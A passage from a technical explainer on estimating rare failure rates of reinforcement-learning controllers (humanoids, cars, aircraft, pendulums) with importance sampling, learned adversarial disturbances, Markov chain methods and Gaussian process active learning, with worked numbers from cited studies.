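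The predictor can also help choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. In plain Monte Carlo testing, 36 versions never failed, so the test could not rank them. Choosing by the weighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain Monte Carlo. The choice matters because reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last version was not the best.

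Accuracy within a factor of three is a lenient standard, which a plain count meets with only about five expected failures. If the 34-fold reduction in episodes also held for a relative error of 10%, the humanoid test would still need about 320,000 episodes. The comparison also leaves out the work of collecting the training log. That is fair for a developer who has kept the log, but a tester who receives the policy from a vendor as a sealed program may have no log to learn from.

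### Why estimation saves less than search

A tester who only wants to find a failure can ignore every start except the riskiest. In the example with deep leans, a tester who begins every run in a lean expects a fall after 1,000 episodes, compared with 91,000 for random testing, so the search is 91 times faster. Estimating the failure rate with the best possible proposal is only 6.4 times more efficient than random testing in the same example, because the tester also has to spend 76% of the runs on upright starts, which cause 9% of the falls.

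The humanoid results fit this explanation. The starts chosen in the search led to a fall about once in 33 runs. If all the humanoid's falls came from starts that risky, those would make up about 1 in 3,300 starts, and a perfect predictor would make estimation 3,300 times more efficient as well. Estimation actually became 34 times more efficient. Most of the difference must come from falls spread over many less risky starts, errors in the predictor, or both.

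Errors in f also harm estimation more than search. A search loses little if f gives one risky posture a low score but another a high score. An estimate must also include falls from the posture with the low score, and the few that appear carry very large weights. Relying more on f can therefore help a search but harm an estimate. When Uesato and colleagues chose the start with the highest predicted risk from ten times as many candidates, their searches became 1.7 times faster for driving and 2.4 times faster for the humanoid.

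### Whether weak and strong policies fail alike

The method assumes that the final policy fails from roughly the same starts as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not sufficient when the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Late in training, for example, a policy might learn a new way to recover its balance that stops it falling from deep leans but makes it trip when its feet start out crossed.

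Suppose another 1% of the starts in the earlier example have crossed feet. The final policy falls in one in 1,000 runs from these starts, but its earlier versions handled them well, so the predictor rates them as safe as upright starts. The true failure rate over all starts is about 2.1 in 100,000. In a test of 15,000 runs, about 115 begin with crossed feet. In eight or nine tests out of ten, none of those runs ends in a fall, and the estimate averages about half the true rate. In the remaining tests, a single such fall makes the estimate more than four times the true rate.

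One of the three safeguards Uesato and colleagues describe comes from training the predictor on weaker policies, which tends to make it overestimate risk. This helps when it raises the predicted risk of starting conditions that would otherwise look too safe, but overestimating every risk by the same factor has no effect.

The humanoid experiments also use a predictor that treats unfamiliar postures as risky. It looks up the 32 most similar postures in the training log and averages their outcomes, giving closer ones more weight. If none is close, the prediction approaches 50%, so the tester will run many episodes from such postures. This reduces the chance of overlooking failures from postures that are missing from the log. It doesn't help with crossed feet in the example, because the log contains many similar postures from which earlier versions of the policy stayed upright.

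The last safeguard is to run plain Monte Carlo alongside the weighted test and use the plain result if it contains several failures. The combined test then takes at most twice as many episodes as plain Monte Carlo. But in the crossed-feet example, 15,000 plain Monte Carlo episodes have a 73% chance of containing no falls, so they would rarely reveal the error.

The experiments give some direct evidence on coverage. Uesato and colleagues argue that if their proposal had badly undersampled some kind of failure, the large weights would have made the estimates erratic. This is better evidence against large gaps in coverage than against small ones. If a failure mode caused a fifth of the falls and almost never appeared in a test, nearly all the estimates could still be within a factor of three of the truth.

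Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the idea on policies that brake a car before an obstacle. In a simple scenario only the car's initial speed varied, and in a harder one the road also had a slippery patch. Random testing took an average of 10,738 episodes to find a crash in the simple scenario and 22,252 in the harder one, while the predictor took 6 and 36. However, they found that the predictor's quality varied greatly with the course of training. They attribute this to the uneven progress of reinforcement learning, which can make earlier failures a poor guide to later ones. Limiting how much the policy could change at each update had little effect.

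They also fitted a mixture of bell curves to the starts that had failed in training, then sampled new starts from it. In the harder scenario, this method took 4 episodes on average to find a failure, fewer than the predictor. In the simple scenario it took 3,991, which Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute to training failures that lay far from the final policy's failures. The predictor learned from the same log but needed only 6 episodes in that scenario, probably because it had learned that higher speeds are more dangerous and could apply this to speeds outside the range of the recorded crashes. Past failures can therefore help even when the final policy fails from different starts, provided that the risk follows a trend the predictor can extend. These experiments measured only how quickly each method found a failure, so they do not show how differences between training failures and the final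 policy's failures affect an estimated failure rate.

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) reuses what testers learned from earlier systems to test a new one. This could greatly reduce the number of samples needed in grid-world and driving tasks, but existing transfer methods sometimes did poorly when the systems behaved differently.

### Later failure predictors

Several successors use training logs to find failures without estimating how often they happen. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced INDAGO, which learns a failure predictor from the log, then uses hill climbing or a genetic algorithm to adjust candidate starts so that their predicted chance of failure rises. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also looks for starts that differ from one another, so that the search doesn't keep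 finding the same failure. *DreamTest* (2026) replaces the direct prediction with a world model, a neural network that learns from the log how episodes unfold step by step. It simulates an episode from each candidate start and estimates whether the episode would end in failure.

These searches don't directly give an estimate of p. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines starting conditions without recording how likely it was to produce each one, so the tester has no proposal density for calculating importance weights.

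He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do record these probabilities in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They tested a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on ground with bumps and hollows. The original policy failed 3.58 times per 10,000 episodes, by falling, hitting the ground hard, getting stuck or running out of time. The criticality world model is a small neural network that rates how dangerous each of 10,000 possible terrain features would be for the robot in its current state. Despite its name, it doesn't simulate episodes.

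The network learns from failures of the policy it will test, so it doesn't depend on earlier versions failing in the same way. This is practical because the policy fails about once in 2,800 episodes, 40 times as often as the humanoid. To get more training data from each failure, He and colleagues label its last four time steps as dangerous. They keep only one in 100 of the safe steps to reduce the imbalance between safe and dangerous examples.

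During a test, the proposal sets the terrain at each step. When any feature scores above 0.3, it normally draws in proportion to the scores with probability 99% and uniformly with probability 1%. Otherwise it draws uniformly, as the operating distribution does. The 1% uniform share prevents any single step from multiplying an episode's weight by more than 100. But weights multiply from step to step, so an episode's weight can still become very large, and a separate rule stops the score-based draws when the accumulated weight moves too far.

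This made failures much more common. He and colleagues compared the original policy with an improved one in 119,920 episodes, and in 681 of them the original failed and the improved one succeeded. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced only about 43 failures of the original policy in that many episodes. But the weighted failures aren't equally informative, so getting 16 times as many failures doesn't mean the test needs only one-sixteenth as many episodes. He and colleagues caution that testers must judge the gain from the weights and outcomes they observe. Their test used about 120,000 episodes per policy, and plain Monte Carlo with that many episodes would already have estimated the original policy's failure rate with a relative error of about 15%.

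They also used weighted tests on a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, where each trial is expensive and the tester controls only where the objects start. From 50 trials, they estimated that the original policy failed 11.15% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. A plain count would need about 140 trials, roughly three times as many, for an interval of similar width. This saving is uncertain because the weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones.

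He and colleagues also use the predictor to improve policies. It selects risky situations for training a specialist policy, and a high risk score during operation can switch control to that specialist. With this arrangement, the legged robot's estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 episodes. But the same predictor guides the training, the switching and the test. If it fails to detect a kind of failure, the specialist gets little practice with it, the original policy stays in control when that failure is likely, and the test rarely samples it. The measured improvement could then be larger than the real one.

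## Changing the disturbances during an episode

Even from a risky starting condition, the robot usually falls only after an unlucky sequence of disturbances. For example, a gust tilts it, a second gust hits before it has recovered, and sensor noise keeps the policy from detecting the tilt. A tester who sets only the starting condition has to wait for such a sequence to happen by chance. If the simulator lets the tester control the disturbances, the tester can choose each one during the episode based on how the robot has responded so far.

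### Testing as a second decision problem

Choosing disturbances step by step is itself a reinforcement learning problem. A second program, the adversary, observes the state of the simulation at each time step and picks the next disturbance. The policy under test becomes part of the adversary's environment. It reacts to the gust, the simulator moves the robot, and the adversary observes the result. Corso and colleagues describe this arrangement as an adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state.)

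Estimating p requires the adversary to draw its disturbances at random from a proposal distribution with known probabilities. An adversary trained only to cause failures would learn to produce hurricanes, and failures in hurricanes are little help in estimating the failure rate in ordinary weather.

Let a be the disturbance at one time step, and let π(a|s) be its probability in state s under the operating distribution. (Textbooks usually write π for the policy under test.) The adversary draws from a proposal q(a|s) instead. An episode τ with T steps then has these densities in real use and in the test:

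r(τ) = P(s₀) · ∏ π(a_t|s_{t−1}) · P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t)

q(τ) = P(s₀) · ∏ q(a_t|s_{t−1}) · P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t)

The factor P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t) contains the physics of the simulator and the reaction of the policy. Nobody can write it down for a large neural network in a complex simulator, but it appears in both lines, so it cancels from the importance weight:

w(τ) = r(τ)/q(τ) = ∏ π(a_t|s_{t−1}) / q(a_t|s_{t−1})

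The tester therefore needs only two numbers per step: the probability of the chosen disturbance in real use and its probability under the proposal. If a gust has probability 0.1 in real use and the adversary picks it with probability 0.4, the weight is multiplied by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. These two numbers are enough even when the simulator has randomness that the adversary does not control, although that randomness limits how far the variance can fall.

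### The ideal proposal at each step

Let V(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in failure, if all further disturbances come from the operating distribution. Let Q(s,a) be the same probability once disturbance a has been chosen. In reinforcement learning, V and Q normally stand for expected future reward. They become failure probabilities when the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. V is the average of Q over the disturbances:

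V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

To match the perfect proposal, which draws only failures, the adversary must draw each disturbance with the probability it would have if the episode were certain to fail. Bayes' rule gives this probability:

q*(a|s) = Q(s,a) π(a|s) / V(s)

A gust that doubles the chance of failure comes up twice as often as in real use. A gust that makes failure impossible never comes up, and one that doesn't change the chance of failure comes up as often as usual.

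Each step now contributes the ratio π/q* = V(s)/Q(s,a) to the weight. If the disturbance settles the next state s′, then Q(s,a) equals V(s′), and the product collapses:

w(τ) = V(s₀)/V(s₁) · V(s₁)/V(s₂) · … · V(s_{T−1})/V(s_T) = V(s₀)

The last denominator is 1 because the episode has ended in failure. Every run from s₀ therefore ends in failure and has the same weight, V(s₀), which is the failure rate from that start. If the starts vary, the tester must also sample the risky ones more often.

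Corso and colleagues note that disturbances do not always determine the next state. When they don't, Q(s,a) is an average over the possible next states, the terms no longer cancel, and the weights differ from run to run. The formula is also no longer the best choice, because the best one now includes a square root, as it does for starting conditions. Since q* also requires the failure rates that the tester is trying to measure, the methods below learn approximations to it.

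Suppose an episode contains ten gusts, each of which is bad with probability 1/4, and the robot falls only if all ten are bad. The failure rate p is then (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The table compares four probabilities of drawing a bad gust. Relative variance is the variance of one run's contribution divided by p². Dividing the relative variance by 0.01 gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10%.

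| Probability of a bad gust in the test | Runs that end in a fall | Weight of each fall | Relative variance per run | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 | 1.05 million | 105 million |
| 1/2 | 1 in 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1,023 | 102,300 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1/365,616 | 1.87 | 187 |
| 1 (ideal) | all | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 |

The formula gives the ideal value of 1. As long as every gust so far has been bad, another bad gust makes the fall four times as likely, so the adversary multiplies the usual probability of a bad gust, 1/4, by four.

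In this example the best choice is the same at every step, but usually it depends on the state. A push to the right topples a robot that is leaning right but steadies one that is leaning left. A proposal that doesn't depend on the state must either favor one direction or spread pushes widely in both.

### How the weights grow with episode length

The weight is a product with one factor per step, so small distortions compound. If the proposal can produce everything that happens in real use, each factor averages 1. The average of the factor's square, called its second moment, is 1 if the proposal matches the operating distribution and larger otherwise. When the steps are independent, the second moments multiply, so a second moment of 1.1 per step grows to 6.7 over 20 steps, about 13,800 over 100 steps and 190 million over 200 steps.

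If the strength of each gust follows a bell curve, shifting the curve by only 0.31 standard deviations gives a second moment of 1.1 per step. After 100 such steps, more than half of the runs have a weight below 0.01, and the average weight of 1 depends on a few runs with very large weights. By the usual measure, which divides the number of runs by the second moment of their weights, 50,000 of these runs are equivalent to fewer than four equally weighted ones.

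In the ten-gust example, the probabilities changed far more at every step, yet the variance decreased, because each change made a fall more likely and all the falls had the same weight. Variance increases when the proposal changes disturbances that have no bearing on the failure. Shifting such a gust by 0.31 standard deviations multiplies the average squared contribution of a run by 1.1 without making failure more likely. The ideal proposal doesn't change these gusts, since Q(s,a) equals V(s) for them, but a learned proposal is slightly wrong everywhere. In a long episode, its errors on hundreds of unimportant steps can add more variance than its changes on the few important steps remove.

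Failures that the proposal rarely produces also get large weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can then collapse even as failures become more frequent in the test.

### Learning after every step

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, learn V and the proposal together. Their method, accelerated policy evaluation, updates V after each move from s to s′:

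V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α · [π(a|s)/q(a|s)] · (c + V(s′))

Here c is 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 otherwise, V is 0 once an episode has ended, and α is a learning rate that shrinks over time. The method then updates the proposal probability of the disturbance just tried, setting it to π(a|s)(c + V(s′))/V(s), which is the ideal formula with the current estimates in place of the true values. It applies a small minimum so that no probability reaches zero, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This update passes information back from each state to the one before it, whereas the cross-entropy method can update only after whole episodes finish. For problems with a limited number of states and disturbances, Xu and colleagues prove that V converges to its true value and the proposal converges to the ideal one.

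The first test used a small grid world, where a policy trained by deep Q-learning had to reach a goal without entering a patch of lava controlled by the adversary. The policy failed in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes. Plain Monte Carlo needed about 19,300 episodes before its estimate settled, and the new method needed about 550. The new method's estimates also varied less, with a spread of about 6% of the true rate or less. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 70,000 episodes to reach a spread of 6%.

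When a problem has too many states for a table of values, Xu and colleagues represent V with a Gaussian process, because it learns from few examples and a neural network might forget the rare failures among so many safe steps. They represent the proposal with a normalizing flow, which lets the proposal have several peaks. They tested this method on a car turning left across the path of another car controlled by the adversary. In the harder of two versions of the test, the turning car crashed 1.70 times per million episodes. Simply counting crashes would take about 1.76 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

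After about 1,000 episodes, the adversary caused a crash in 75% of runs, but the failure-rate estimates were still inaccurate. Over five repetitions, they averaged 1.08 per million too high, and their spread was 2.88 per million, or 1.7 times the true failure rate. Their root-mean-square error was 3.07 per million. Always estimating zero would give a smaller error of 1.70 per million, but would be useless for judging safety. The method can find the right order of magnitude from very few runs, but its estimates can still differ widely between repetitions.

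A version of the cross-entropy method caused crashes even more often in this test, but its estimate of the failure rate was practically zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on some of the failure modes and missed the rest. On a third task, a lunar lander that failed 1.3 times per 1,000 episodes, their method's estimates had a spread of 1.28 per 1,000, compared with 0.42 for plain Monte Carlo. These figures contradict their statement that their method has the lower variance on this task.

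### A proposal that missed half the failures

Corso and colleagues developed two algorithms in 2022. Their policy-gradient algorithm takes the cross-entropy update and applies it to a neural network q_θ(a|s) that takes the state as input. After each batch of 200 runs, it adjusts θ to increase

Σ w(τ) Σ log q_θ(a_t|s_{t−1})

where the outer sum covers the runs beyond the current threshold and the inner sum covers the steps of each run. Every disturbance in a failed run becomes more probable in the state where it occurred, in proportion to the weight of the run. Policy-gradient methods in ordinary reinforcement learning do the same with reward in place of the weight. They reduce noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it. That shortcut does not work here, because the weight depends on every step of the run.

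The value-based algorithm trains a neural network to predict Q from individual steps. When there are only a few possible disturbances, it calculates q* directly from the formula. When disturbances are continuous, it cannot try them all, so it fits a bell curve to the formula.

They tested both algorithms on a pendulum that a simple rule-based controller balances for 20 time steps against random torques. The pendulum can fall left or right, and with continuous torques it falls 19.6 times per million runs. Each algorithm had 50,000 runs, in which plain counting would find about one fall on average.

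With a single bell-curve proposal, the policy-gradient algorithm underestimated the failure rate by 51% on average over ten repetitions, with a spread of 2 percentage points. It usually found one direction of falling and missed the other. The repetitions agreed closely because each measured about half of the failures accurately. A tester who did not know the true rate would probably have taken this agreement as a sign that the estimate was accurate.

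Corso and colleagues corrected the problem by training several proposals at once. After each batch, they assigned every run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then refit each proposal only to its own runs. Two proposals that begin with slightly different behaviour then specialize, one in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right. With two proposals, the average error shrank from −51% to −4%, with a spread of 12 percentage points. Their reference rate came from 5 million plain runs, which would contain about 98 falls. It is therefore uncertain by about 10%, which is too imprecise to establish whether a bias of 4% is real.

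More proposals did not always help. Four proposals gave an average error of 2% but a spread of 27 points. The value-based algorithm gained less, and with two proposals it still underestimated by 19% on average. Training pushed each of its proposals to cover falls in both directions, probably because they learned from the same store of past runs. Pretraining the proposals to match the operating distribution generally helped, since it kept the first weights close to 1.

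In Corso and colleagues' initial experiments, both algorithms failed when the adversary had to choose many numbers at each step. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of approximating complicated distributions in many dimensions, and suggest trying proposal distributions more flexible than bell curves. This matters for a humanoid, whose disturbances might include a shove and separate noise on each of 21 joints.

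### Longer episodes with SPAIS

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer developed SPAIS, short for state-dependent proposal adaptive importance sampling, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. It still draws disturbances from a bell curve at each step, with a neural network that sets the centre and spread for the current state. The main change is in the training. In the earlier policy-gradient algorithm, one run with an enormous weight can dominate an update. SPAIS keeps a set of runs and trains on all of them equally:

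1. Draw a new batch of runs from the current proposal and store their scores and weights.
2. Multiply each weight by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 for safe runs to 1 for clear failures.
3. Pair each new run with a run in the set. Replace the old run with probability min(1, w_new/w_old), where w_new and w_old are the adjusted weights.
4. Refit the proposal to the updated set, and return to step 1.
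5. After a fixed number of rounds, estimate p from all the stored runs with their original weights.

The third step is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. A run with a large weight enters the set easily and stays for many rounds, so it influences the proposal gradually. The smooth factor in the second step lets a run that nearly failed replace one that was completely safe. Without this factor, the set could not improve until a run failed.

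Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on four systems: the same pendulum, a simulated car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and a system that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials of 50,000 runs, as a percentage of the true failure rate. The cross-entropy version here uses the same proposal at every state.

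| System | Steps per run | Disturbance values per step | Failures per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Corso's policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1 | 19.6 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 100 | 5 | 59.0 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 1 | 22.3 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 6 | 65.9 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

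The policy-gradient algorithm underestimated the rate by 91% on average for both aircraft systems. SPAIS did best on every system, including the F-16, where each run has 1,200 random values. Judging by the bias and spread of its estimates, a plain count of failures would need about 12 times as many runs to be as accurate on aircraft collision avoidance, and about 200 times as many on the pendulum, with the other systems in between.

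The learned disturbances also show how the systems fail. For the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller would have pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The pendulum first tilts one way or the other by chance, and the learned proposal then pushes it further in that direction. One bell curve at each state can therefore cover falls in both directions, so the failure in the earlier pendulum experiment came at least partly from the training, not only from the shape of the proposal.

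The four failure rates in these tests span only about 2 to 7 per 100,000, because Delecki and colleagues needed 10 million plain runs of each system for a reference. When failures are rarer, the first rounds of training have less to learn from. The pendulum and the car also follow fixed rules, and a trained neural network may fail in more irregular ways.

### Intervening only at critical moments

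Almost every step in a driving test is unimportant, usually because no other car is close enough to cause a crash, whatever it does in the next second. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues used this fact in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* to train the adversary and keep its weights under control.

Their adversary controls the cars around the tested car. These normally drive according to a model of recorded human traffic. At each moment, a separate calculation estimates whether the tested car could crash within a short time, such as one second. If it could, a neural network chooses the probability that a nearby car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. At all other moments, the traffic behaves as usual, so the ratio in the weight is exactly 1.

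Training also uses only the critical moments. Feng and colleagues delete the other steps from each training episode and join the remaining ones. In a preliminary task, which trained the network simply to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned from the shortened episodes but made no progress with the full ones, because useful steps were too rare in them.

To estimate the crash rate, the network has to reduce the variance of the estimate, which is a different goal from causing as many crashes as possible. Feng and colleagues derive the reward from the variance itself. The average squared contribution of a run under the proposal q can also be written as an average over runs from some other distribution q_b:

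∫ c r²/q dτ = average over runs from q_b of c · (r/q) · (r/q_b)

They therefore give each run that crashes a reward of −(r/q)(r/q_b) and every other run a reward of zero. Maximizing the average reward then minimizes the variance. The runs must come from a fixed q_b. When Feng and colleagues drew them from the changing proposal, the crash rate rose during training, but the finished test environment underestimated the true crash rate. They prove that the best q_b is nearly the inverse of the proposal, which makes sense because the network has most to learn from crashes that its proposal rarely produces.

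In simulated two-lane traffic, the tested car crashed 0.158 times per million drives of 400 m. Estimating this rate with a relative standard error of about 18% took 91,000 drives with the adversary, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million ordinary drives needed. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent with the adversary as in ordinary traffic, so the increase in failures again greatly overstates the gain in precision. The 91,000 drives don't include training the adversary, but the same adversary, without retraining, also reduced the number of drives needed to test a second driving model by a factor of about 1,000.

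The reduction in testing was only modestly smaller for longer drives. On a three-lane road, the method reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 2,300 for drives of 400 m and 940 for drives of 25 km. If the adversary had slightly altered every step, the weights on the longer drives would have become useless. At both distances, training skipped more than 99% of the steps.

Feng and colleagues compared their estimates with 234 million ordinary drives and found agreement on the total crash rate, the types of crash and their severity. But that many drives would contain only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a moderate error in the estimates for one of the less common types.

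They also tested a real car on two closed tracks, with the surrounding traffic simulated and fed into the car's software. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each, over 100,000 times as many. Nobody could run that many track tests to check the estimates. The stated precision is calculated from the spread of the weights in those 100 or so tests, so it would not reflect a type of crash that never occurred in them.

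### Finding the likeliest failure first

A different approach separates the search for failures from the estimate. Adaptive stress testing, an established search method, uses a reinforcement learning adversary to look for the most probable failure. At each step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, plus a bonus if it causes a failure. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary gets a higher total reward for causing a failure with three ordinary gusts in a row than with one hurricane.

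In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) turned the result into a proposal distribution. At each step, the test draws from the operating distribution with probability 5%, and otherwise from the same distribution shifted to centre on the adversary's preferred disturbance. They tried it on an aircraft that drifts sideways for ten steps as it lands, a case where they could calculate the exact failure rate, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes, 10 million test runs gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

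The aircraft in this example does not correct its course, so the adversary's task was easy. Lipkis and Agogino report that incompletely trained adversaries consistently led to underestimates, and that estimates tend to be less accurate in longer episodes. They also explain how to combine several failure modes. The tester must pick one mode at the start of a run and keep to it, because pushes that switched at random between left and right would cancel each other out.

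Two years later, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), they replaced the importance weights with a Markov chain. The chain starts from the adversary's most probable failure, which avoids the long search that such chains otherwise need, and then produces further failures in the proportions in which they really occur.

Failures alone do not reveal how rare they are, so a second calculation connects them to ordinary runs. Let d(τ) be the closest that a run came to failure, with d = 0 for a failure, and let β be a scaling constant. For each θ between 0 and 1, a chain samples from

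q_θ(τ) ∝ r(τ) · exp(β d(τ)/ln θ)

When θ is near 0, the exponential is close to 1 and the chain produces ordinary runs. As θ approaches 1, ln θ approaches zero from below and the exponential falls toward 0 for every run except failures. The total mass of the unnormalized distribution falls from 1 to p as θ goes from 0 to 1. The algorithm estimates the slope of the log of this mass at many random values of θ, and the average slope is an estimate of ln p. Like neural bridge sampling, this method needs a failure score that indicates when a run is getting close to failure.

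In a test on a five-step random walk, the true failure rate p was 9.85 × 10⁻¹², so ln p was −25.34. About 10 million runs gave an estimate of −25.48 for ln p, with a standard error of 0.58. The corresponding estimate of p was 13% too low, and one standard error is a factor of nearly 1.8 in either direction. Simply counting failures would need around 300 billion runs for similar precision.

Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high by an average of about 0.7 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.58, that would make a typical estimate about 50% too high. Lipkis and Agogino found that the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, but have not yet explained it. They also sampled failures of a hovering drone whose controller contained a programming error, but did not report a failure rate. The method's estimates therefore remain untested on a system that reacts to its disturbances.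 As in splitting, a chain that starts from one failure mode may also never reach another.

### Reweighting the policy's own actions

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For these policies, the tester can change those probabilities instead of the disturbances. The weight formula stays the same, but a is now the policy's action and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing it.

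Suppose a driving policy must brake at two moments in an episode and fails to brake at each with probability 1/1,000. It crashes only if it misses both, which happens once in a million episodes. If the tester makes it miss each with probability 1/2 and leaves all other actions alone, a quarter of the runs end in a crash, each with weight 0.002² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. About 300 runs are then enough to estimate the crash probability with a relative error of 10%.

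This works only for failures that the policy's own random choices can cause. If a crash depends mainly on a pedestrian stepping into the road, changing the probability of braking does little to reduce the variance. Many policies act randomly in training but always take the best-rated action once deployed, which leaves nothing to reweight. Corso and colleagues therefore control the environment instead. The tester also needs the probability of every action, which may not be available if the policy is a sealed program.

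Language models fit this description well because they generate text by drawing one word fragment at a time from probabilities the developer can read. A long answer can contain thousands of draws, each of which multiplies the weight by another factor. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* looks for a proposal that makes every failing output more likely by a similar factor, which keeps the failures' weights close together.

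## How Gaussian process active learning estimates a failure rate

The methods described so far make failures more common, count them, and then correct the count. With a Gaussian process, the tester instead uses a few runs to learn the boundary between starting conditions that end in failure and those that don't, then calculates how much of the operating distribution lies on the failing side.

This method is simplest when the same starting condition always gives the same outcome, for example because the simulator has no gusts. When outcomes are random, there is no sharp boundary between the starting conditions that lead to failure and those that don't. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024) show in *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* that noise in the score generally raises the measured failure rate.

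### Locating a threshold

Suppose the robot's starts differ only in how far it leans forward. Let x be the lean in standard deviations, so that x follows a standard bell curve in real use, with negative values for backward leans. The robot falls exactly when x exceeds 3.719. Its failure rate is then p = 1 − Φ(3.719), or about 10⁻⁴, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable lies below x. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 6 million runs to measure this rate with a relative error of 4%.

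A tester who knows that there is a single threshold can find it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. A start at x = 0 succeeds and a start at x = 6 fails, so the threshold lies between them. A run at x = 3 succeeds, which narrows the interval to between 3 and 6. Each further run halves the interval again, and after ten halvings it is 6/1,024, or about 0.006, wide. Its midpoint is therefore at most about 0.003 from the threshold. The density of the bell curve near the threshold is about 0.0004, so using the midpoint as the threshold changes p by at most about 0.0000012, or 1.2% of p. The test takes 12 runs, including the first two.

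This hardly changes when failures are much rarer. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the threshold is at 6.0, and an error of 0.01 in its position changes p by about 6% instead of 4%. Halving the error once more is enough to offset that increase, whereas simply counting failures would take 100,000 times as many runs.

Twelve runs are enough only because we know there is a single threshold. If the robot also fell from leans between 1.000 and 1.001, the true failure rate would be more than three times as high, and none of those runs would reveal it. In practice, starting conditions have several inputs, so the boundary is a curve or surface of unknown shape. A Gaussian process makes a more flexible assumption, that similar starts give similar results.

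### What a Gaussian process predicts

Let the margin g(x) be the failure score of a run from start x, such as head height, minus the threshold for failure, so that the robot falls when g(x) ≤ 0. Before any runs, a Gaussian process describes the unknown margin at each start by a bell curve, and treats the margins at different starts as correlated. The kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the margins at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

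k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here v is the variance of the margin before any runs, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two starts can be before their margins become nearly unrelated. With several inputs, each can have its own length scale.

Suppose the tester has run n starts and observed the margins y₁, …, y_n, which form a column y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between those starts, and let k(x) be the column of kernel values between a new start x and each of them. If the mean before any runs is zero, the margin at x now follows a bell curve with this mean and variance:

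m(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

These are the posterior mean and variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed margins, and the variance is zero at starts the tester has already run. With v = 1 and a single run, the formulas reduce to m(x) = k·y₁ and σ²(x) = 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between x and that run. Half a length scale away, k is 0.88, so the predicted margin is 88% of the observed one, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Three length scales away, k is 0.01, so the run provides almost no information about the margin there.

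Engineering papers often call the method kriging, a name from geostatistics. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) dates the idea to around 1960, when researchers began using it in time series analysis, optimization and geostatistics.

The kernel determines how smooth the model assumes the margin to be. As Li and Wang (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, the squared exponential kernel assumes a function with derivatives of every order, which rules out jumps and kinks. Matérn kernels have a parameter that sets the smoothness. When the parameter is 5/2, the kernel assumes a function with two derivatives, and when it is 1/2, the kernel becomes v · exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), which describes functions that are continuous but jagged.

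This assumption affects how much each run reduces uncertainty at nearby points. With v = 1, the standard deviation a tenth of a length scale from a run is 0.10 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.43 under the Matérn 1/2 kernel. The smoother kernel therefore needs fewer runs, but it will give wrong predictions with small standard deviations if the margin jumps, for instance because the robot's foot catches on a ledge beyond a certain lean.

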